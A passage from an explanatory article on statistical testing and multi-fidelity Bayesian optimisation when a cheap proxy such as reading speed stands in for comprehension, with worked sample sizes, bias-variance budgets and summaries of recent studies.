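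Once the makers use quiz results to decide when to stop, the winner's curse applies to the quiz scores too, so they need a final test with new readers, new texts and a number of participants fixed in advance. They should also check whether some groups, such as slow readers, lose out. *PROXIMA* (2026), a framework for auditing proxies in online experiments, looks for groups of users in which a proxy fails. A successful final test supports only the layout tested, and the next layout from the same search will need its own test.

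### How many answers a comprehension test needs

Suppose 70% of answers are correct with the original layout, and the makers want to detect a fall to 65%. They accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal distribution. The number of independent answers needed for each layout is

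n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.70 and p₂ = 0.65, this gives 7.85 × 0.4375 / 0.0025, or about 1,375 answers per layout. Detecting a 10-point fall would take about 350 answers per layout, and a 2-point fall about 8,400.

The formula assumes that each answer comes from a different person. Ten answers from one reader contain less information than ten from ten readers, because a skilled reader tends to get most of them right. If each reader gives ten answers and those answers have a correlation of 0.1, the makers need 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many answers, or about 2,610 per layout. That takes 261 readers per layout, still far fewer than the 1,375 needed with one answer each. Having each person read with both layouts, in random order, usually reduces the number further because it removes differences in skill from the comparison.

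The font experiments that reported faster reading without a loss of comprehension mostly had far fewer questions or very easy ones.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal

Suppose the new layout lowers comprehension from 70% to 65%, but the makers collect only 100 answers per layout. The test has about a 12% chance of finding a significant difference. Otherwise, the makers could report that comprehension had not changed significantly, although readers understood less.

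If the scores are 70% and 68%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 11, so the data are compatible with both no change and a serious loss.

To show that two layouts are about equal, the makers need an *equivalence test*. Before collecting data, they choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then run two tests, one to rule out a loss as large as the margin and one to rule out a gain that large. With a 5% error rate for each test, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. If only part of the interval does, the result is inconclusive.

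If the two layouts are truly equal at 70% and the margin is 3 points, the makers need about 4,000 independent answers per layout for an 80% chance of passing. An observed loss of 1 point would then pass, with an interval from −2.7 to +0.7, but an observed loss of 2 points would fail. To rule out only harm, the makers can use a *non-inferiority test*, which checks just the lower end of the interval and needs about 2,900 answers per layout.

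A margin of 5 points would reduce these numbers to about 1,440 and 1,040, but the makers can't choose a margin just to make the test smaller. In the large Google experiment on simplified texts, the researchers treated a gain of 3.9 points as a clear success. If a gain that size matters, a test that permits a loss of 5 points is too lenient.

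## Dividing a budget between the proxy and the target

If the makers of the reading app find that speed tracks comprehension only imperfectly, they can keep using it, because timing a reader costs far less than giving a quiz. But they have to decide how much of their budget to spend on each measurement and how to combine the results.

### Sixteen quiz answers against any number of timings

When the makers estimate a layout's comprehension from *n* measurements, the average squared error is

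squared error = bias² + noise variance / n

If 80% of readers would answer a quiz question correctly with this layout, a single answer, scored 1 or 0, has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. Averaging 16 answers from different readers then gives a squared error of 0.16 / 16 = 0.01. If speed, converted to the same scale, has a bias of 0.1, its squared error can't fall below 0.1² = 0.01, so 16 answers are as accurate as an unlimited number of timings. In Lage and colleagues' simulation with decision trees, a few measurements of the right quantity also usually beat precise measurements of the wrong one.

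On a small budget, timings can still be the better purchase. Let a timing cost 1 unit and have noise of 0.2, and let a quiz answer cost 10 units. With 100 units, the makers can buy 10 answers, for a squared error of 0.016, or 100 timings, for an error of 0.0104. Answers become the better choice above about 156 units. At 160 units, a mixture beats both, provided that the bias really is 0.1:

| What 160 units buy | Squared error if the bias is 0.1 | Squared error if the bias is 0.3 |
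|---|---|---|
| 160 timings | 0.0103 | 0.0903 |
| 16 answers | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 20 timings and 14 answers, with equal weight on each estimate | 0.0059 | 0.0259 |

The mixture works because averaging the two estimates halves the error from each, and the errors are unrelated. Most of its measurements are timings, but seven eighths of the money is spent on quiz answers. If the bias is 0.3, the mixture does worse than answers alone, so the makers need a rough idea of the bias before they combine the two.

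A bias that two layouts share cancels out when the makers compare them. If the biases differ by *d*, the squared error of the comparison is

d² + 2 × noise variance / n

With *d* = 0.1, 32 quiz answers per layout are as accurate as unlimited timings, but with *d* = 0.02 it takes 800. A difference in bias can't change which layout wins if the true difference between the layouts is larger. If the makers have good reason to believe that *d* is small, they can therefore use speed to drop clearly worse layouts and save the quiz for close comparisons.

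*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Long-Term Experimentation* (2025) likewise argues that an unbiased measure isn't always the right one. In its model, the harm from bias grows with the square of the bias, and the harm from noise in proportion to the standard error.

### Weights that depend on the size of the test

Companies that run online experiments often measure both the proxy and the target, but the target responds too weakly for most experiments to detect a change. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) derives the best weighted average of the two for deciding which changes to launch. The weight on the target rises with the number of people in the experiment, because a larger experiment reduces noise but not the mismatch between proxy and target.

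Chou applied this to 15 Netflix experiments in which the target was plays and the proxy was clicks. About 60% of the versions tested significantly affected clicks, but only about 25% significantly affected plays. With fewer than about 2 million people per group, the best rule used clicks alone. At 5 million, it put 52% of the weight on clicks, and at 25 million only about 10%. The blend had a higher expected gain in plays than either measure alone, but Chou calculated the gains with the same fitted model that set the weights, so this isn't an independent test.

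Relying on the proxy alone lets through more changes that affect clicks but not plays as experiments get larger, because a larger experiment is more likely to detect their effect on clicks. With the values in Chou's simulation, where the true effects have a correlation of 0.8, a clicks-only rule would launch about 28% of the changes that have no effect on plays when each group has 1,000 people, and about 45% when each has 20,000.

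If the makers have several proxies, they also need to allow for overlap between them. Two proxies that both track the target but rise and fall together shouldn't both get a large weight. Tripuraneni and colleagues compare this to investing, where an investor shouldn't put too much money into two shares that move together.

### Buying cheap and costly measurements

Chou's method decides between versions that someone has already tested. *Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation* also chooses which layout to test next and whether to buy the cheap measurement or the costly one. It uses a Gaussian process that covers both. In a common form, the correlation between a score at position *x* from source *s* and a score at *x′* from source *s′* is

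k(x, x′) × r(s, s′)

The first factor is the kernel from ordinary Bayesian optimisation, and the second expresses how closely the two sources agree.

Suppose the makers' uncertainty about comprehension at some position has a standard deviation of 1, and a quiz there has noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. The quiz removes 1 / (1 + 0.16), or 86%, of the variance. A noiseless speed test whose correlation with comprehension is 0.9 removes 0.9², or 81%. If the speed test costs a tenth as much, it removes over nine times as much variance for the same money. Repeating it at that position would add nothing, while a quiz there would remove 54% of the remaining variance. The search therefore tends to use speed tests at many positions first, and quizzes later at the promising ones. But if the correlation is 0.5 and the speed test costs half as much as the quiz, the quiz is the better purchase even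 at the start.

Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues (2024), in *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research*, suggest using a cheap source if it costs less than a tenth as much as the direct measurement and accounts for more than 80% of the variation in it. In a search for easily polarised molecules, a source that cost a sixth as much and accounted for 99% of the variation cut the cost of the search by up to 56%. With a source that cost half as much and accounted for 49%, one method saved 7% and another did worse than direct measurement alone. *A Fused Gaussian Process Bandit Framework for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) also finds that most of the benefit disappears when the cheap measurement costs half as much as the direct one.

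These thresholds come from a few chemistry problems and standard test functions. Reading measures may be far from meeting them, since Gruteke Klein, Shubi and colleagues found only a weak link between simpler wording and comprehension gains in news paragraphs.

The order of the tests matters too. In *Experimenting, Fast and Slow* (2025), Feng, Daulton and colleagues at Meta describe an experiment in which the version that looked best on the first day was no longer the best a week later. Their method starts one long experiment, typically two weeks, on versions spread across the range. Meanwhile, they run a series of experiments lasting a few days on versions that the search selects, and a model uses the long experiment to predict those versions' long-term results. The whole search takes as long as one long experiment, and they report savings of over 60% compared with running long experiments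 one after another. The app's makers could copy this design by testing a spread of layouts with a quiz a month later, while running quick tests on others.

### When the cheap source misleads

Multi-fidelity methods have to learn how well their sources agree, and they can waste much of the budget doing so. Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources*, using a standard function of six variables and a second source that cost a fifth as much as direct measurement. The search sped up when the second source was a biased version of the same function, but when it was an unrelated function, the search never did as well as one that used only direct measurements. Even when the irrelevant source cost 80% as much as direct measurement, a leading method spent 82% of its budget on it.

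Their remedy runs a cautious search alongside the multi-fidelity one. At each step, the cautious search proposes a direct measurement, and the algorithm makes it unless two conditions hold:

- The combined model is already nearly certain of the target's value at the position that the cautious search proposed.
- The multi-fidelity search's own proposal offers enough information about the best target score for its cost.

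If both conditions hold, the algorithm follows the multi-fidelity proposal. It also gives the cautious search the combined model's prediction in place of the result that search would have measured, and the cautious search continues much as if it had made the measurement.

Mikkola and colleagues prove that, with strict enough settings, the robust search is unlikely to do much worse than one that uses only direct measurements. The loss their bound allows grows exponentially with the number of tests, so the guarantee is useful only in the first few rounds. In their experiments, the method usually avoided the damage from bad proxies and kept some of the benefit of good ones. With an excellent proxy, though, one robust version eventually did worse than the ordinary version of the same method.

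The guarantee also assumes that the combined model describes the sources correctly. This could fail on the app's slider, where speed and comprehension rise together only while the lines are short. A model that assumes the same agreement everywhere, and is fitted to quiz results only for short lines, could greatly understate the uncertainty about comprehension at 0.8. The first condition would then hold when it shouldn't. Quizzing some readers across the whole slider at the start would reduce this risk.

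A newer approach trains the optimiser in advance to detect unreliable sources. In *In-Context Black-Box Optimization with Unreliable Feedback*, Blumer, Martinelli and Kaski (2026) trained a neural network on simulated searches in which the proxy feedback ranged from very informative to misleading. On a new problem, the network compares the feedback with the direct results so far and adjusts how much it relies on it, without further training.

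In one test, the goal was an aircraft wing section with a high ratio of lift to drag, but the cheap feedback measured only lift. The researchers scaled regret so that the best starting design scored 1 and the best available design 0, then added it up over 30 tests:

| Method | Total regret when feedback measured lift only | Total regret when feedback was a rougher estimate of the same ratio |
|---|---|---|
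| Trained optimiser, two versions | 3.6 and 4.3 | 0.02 and 0.01 |
| Feedback used on a fixed schedule, two versions | 7.8 and 8.2 | 0.10 and 0.11 |
| Following the feedback alone | 24.2 | 0.02 |
| Random choice | 12.7 | 12.7 |

Following lift alone was almost twice as bad as choosing at random. The trained optimiser stopped favouring high-lift designs after a few tests, yet it lost almost nothing when the feedback was good. Its shift away from high-lift designs depended on its training, because total regret with lift-only feedback rose to 24.6 for a version trained on feedback derived from the full goal, about the same as following the feedback alone.

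The optimiser did worse when the feedback was smooth but ranked the options wrongly across the whole range, which is similar to the app's problem with long lines. Blumer and colleagues tested it only on problems with two or three variables and on feedback that didn't change during the search. People's ratings can drift, so a version for human feedback would need further work.

### Weighted scores and minimum levels

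Besides being evidence about comprehension, speed may matter to readers for its own sake, as may comfort. Designers then have to decide how much of one to give up for another. Cai, Niklaus and colleagues (2023) faced this choice in *THERIF* when they evaluated three preset combinations of font and spacing, which they had developed by letting hundreds of people adjust a text to their liking and grouping similar results.

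In a survey of 1,608 people who had difficulty reading, 75.6% said comprehension was important to them, 71.1% said comfort was and 34.9% said speed was. Cai and colleagues divided each figure by the total to get

score = 42% × comprehension + 39% × comfort + 19% × speed

These votes show how many people care about each quality, but not how much of one they would give up for another. If everyone ticked both comprehension and comfort as important, the two would get equal weights, even if everyone considered comprehension essential and comfort merely pleasant. Cai and colleagues say there is no right way to combine the measures.

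They then tested the three presets against a standard layout with 140 readers. In every group of readers they examined, at least one preset scored higher than the standard layout. This is weak evidence, because if all four layouts were equally good, at least one preset would still score higher than the standard layout in a given group 75% of the time.

The formula can also favour a layout that people understand much less well. In this invented example, all three qualities are on a scale from 0 to 100:

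| Layout | Comprehension | Comfort | Speed | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 50 | 66.5 |
| B | 65 | 75 | 70 | 69.9 |
| C | 76 | 66 | 58 | 68.7 |

B wins even though its comprehension score is 15 points lower than A's. Under these weights, about 1.1 points of comfort or 2.2 points of speed make up for a lost point of comprehension. A search that can easily raise comfort and speed will keep trading comprehension for them. If the makers instead require a comprehension score of at least 75 and then choose the highest weighted score, they get C.

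A minimum level has drawbacks too. It treats 74 as unacceptable and 75 as fine, and someone has to choose the number. If the makers maximise only speed above the minimum, they give no credit for further comprehension, so the search will tend to end up close to the minimum. A weighted score makes sense if readers would accept less comprehension in exchange for more speed, while a minimum is safer if some loss of understanding would defeat the purpose of reading, as with instructions for taking a medicine.

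### Noise in the measure with the minimum

A minimum score protects readers only if the makers can tell which layouts meet it. Suppose the minimum is 75% correct answers, and the makers collect 100 independent answers per layout. A layout with a true score of 70% will still reach 75 correct answers about 16% of the time. If the makers test twenty such layouts and choose the fastest that passes, they will have about three to choose from on average, all below the minimum. A layout with a true score of exactly 75% will fail almost half the time.

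The makers can instead require a 95% probability that the true score is at least 75%. The layout would need about 82 correct answers out of 100, or about 773 out of 1,000, if nothing else is known about it. This rule rejects more good layouts when the test is smaller.

Noise complicates the search as well as the final choice. The usual method multiplies a layout's expected improvement over the best acceptable layout so far by the probability that the new layout meets the minimum. With noisy results, it is uncertain which tested layouts are acceptable, and therefore what score a new one has to beat. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (Letham, Karrer and colleagues, 2019) handles this by averaging over the possible true scores of all the options tested so far. The method was developed for experiments at Facebook, which has used it for dozens of searches.

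Two rules for making the final choice can disagree. Suppose one layout is 20 words per minute faster than the original and has a 60% chance of meeting the minimum for comprehension, while another is 10 faster and has a 95% chance. A rule that multiplies gain by probability selects the first layout, which scores 12 against 9.5. A rule that requires at least a 95% chance of meeting the minimum selects the second. Letham and colleagues note that teams often prefer to make this decision themselves when it will have lasting effects.

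### Simulated readers

Another way to save money is to replace most of the human tests with simulated readers. Bai and colleagues (2026) propose optimising layouts with a program that learns by trial and error where to look in a text, when to go back and when to stop. Designers can change the limits on its vision, memory and time to represent different people. For each layout, it predicts eye movements, reading time and comprehension. It could also use a real reader's eye movements to predict what they will do next and adjust the text as they read.

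This approach assumes that people read about as well as their limits allow, and that the program models those limits correctly. Earlier models of this kind have reproduced some effects of time pressure and divided attention. But in Bai and colleagues' examples, such as reading while walking or driving, the improvements are only predicted by the model.

The new proxy is the simulated reader's comprehension score. If the program misrepresents how people get from the end of a long line back to the margin, every simulated reader has the same error, so running more of them doesn't help. The safest use would be as the low-fidelity source in a robust multi-fidelity search, with human quizzes as the high-fidelity source, so that a high simulated score isn't mistaken for the final result.

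### Goals in ordinary language

Makers who can't choose weights or a minimum might still be able to describe what they want, for example, "Speed is useful, but not if people miss the main point." In *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a language model asks a person about their goals and the results so far, then judges which result in a pair the person would prefer. A Gaussian process learns from these judgements, and ordinary Bayesian optimisation chooses the next tests.

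Kobalczyk and colleagues tested the method on ten problems, including car safety and indoor climate. One written message per round could help more than 8 to 16 pairwise choices, especially early in the search, because a message can describe a whole goal while a choice only compares two results. The advantage shrank as the other methods collected more data. Asking the language model to compare pairs worked better than asking it for numerical scores.

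In these tests, a language model with a description of the true goal answered in place of a real person, and in the main experiments the same type of model interpreted its answers. Real people may be vaguer, contradict themselves or change their minds, so the results probably overstate how well the method would work with them.

LILO assumes that people can say what they want and that the language model interprets it correctly. The model's judgement of their preferences becomes the new proxy. The Gaussian process allows for random mistakes in these judgements, but not for a consistent misreading, such as taking "easy to understand" to mean "short sentences". The makers could check a sample of the judgements with the person who wrote the goal. The method also depends on what the makers measure. If they record only reading times, the language model has no evidence of which layout people understood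 better, however clearly the makers ask for comprehension.
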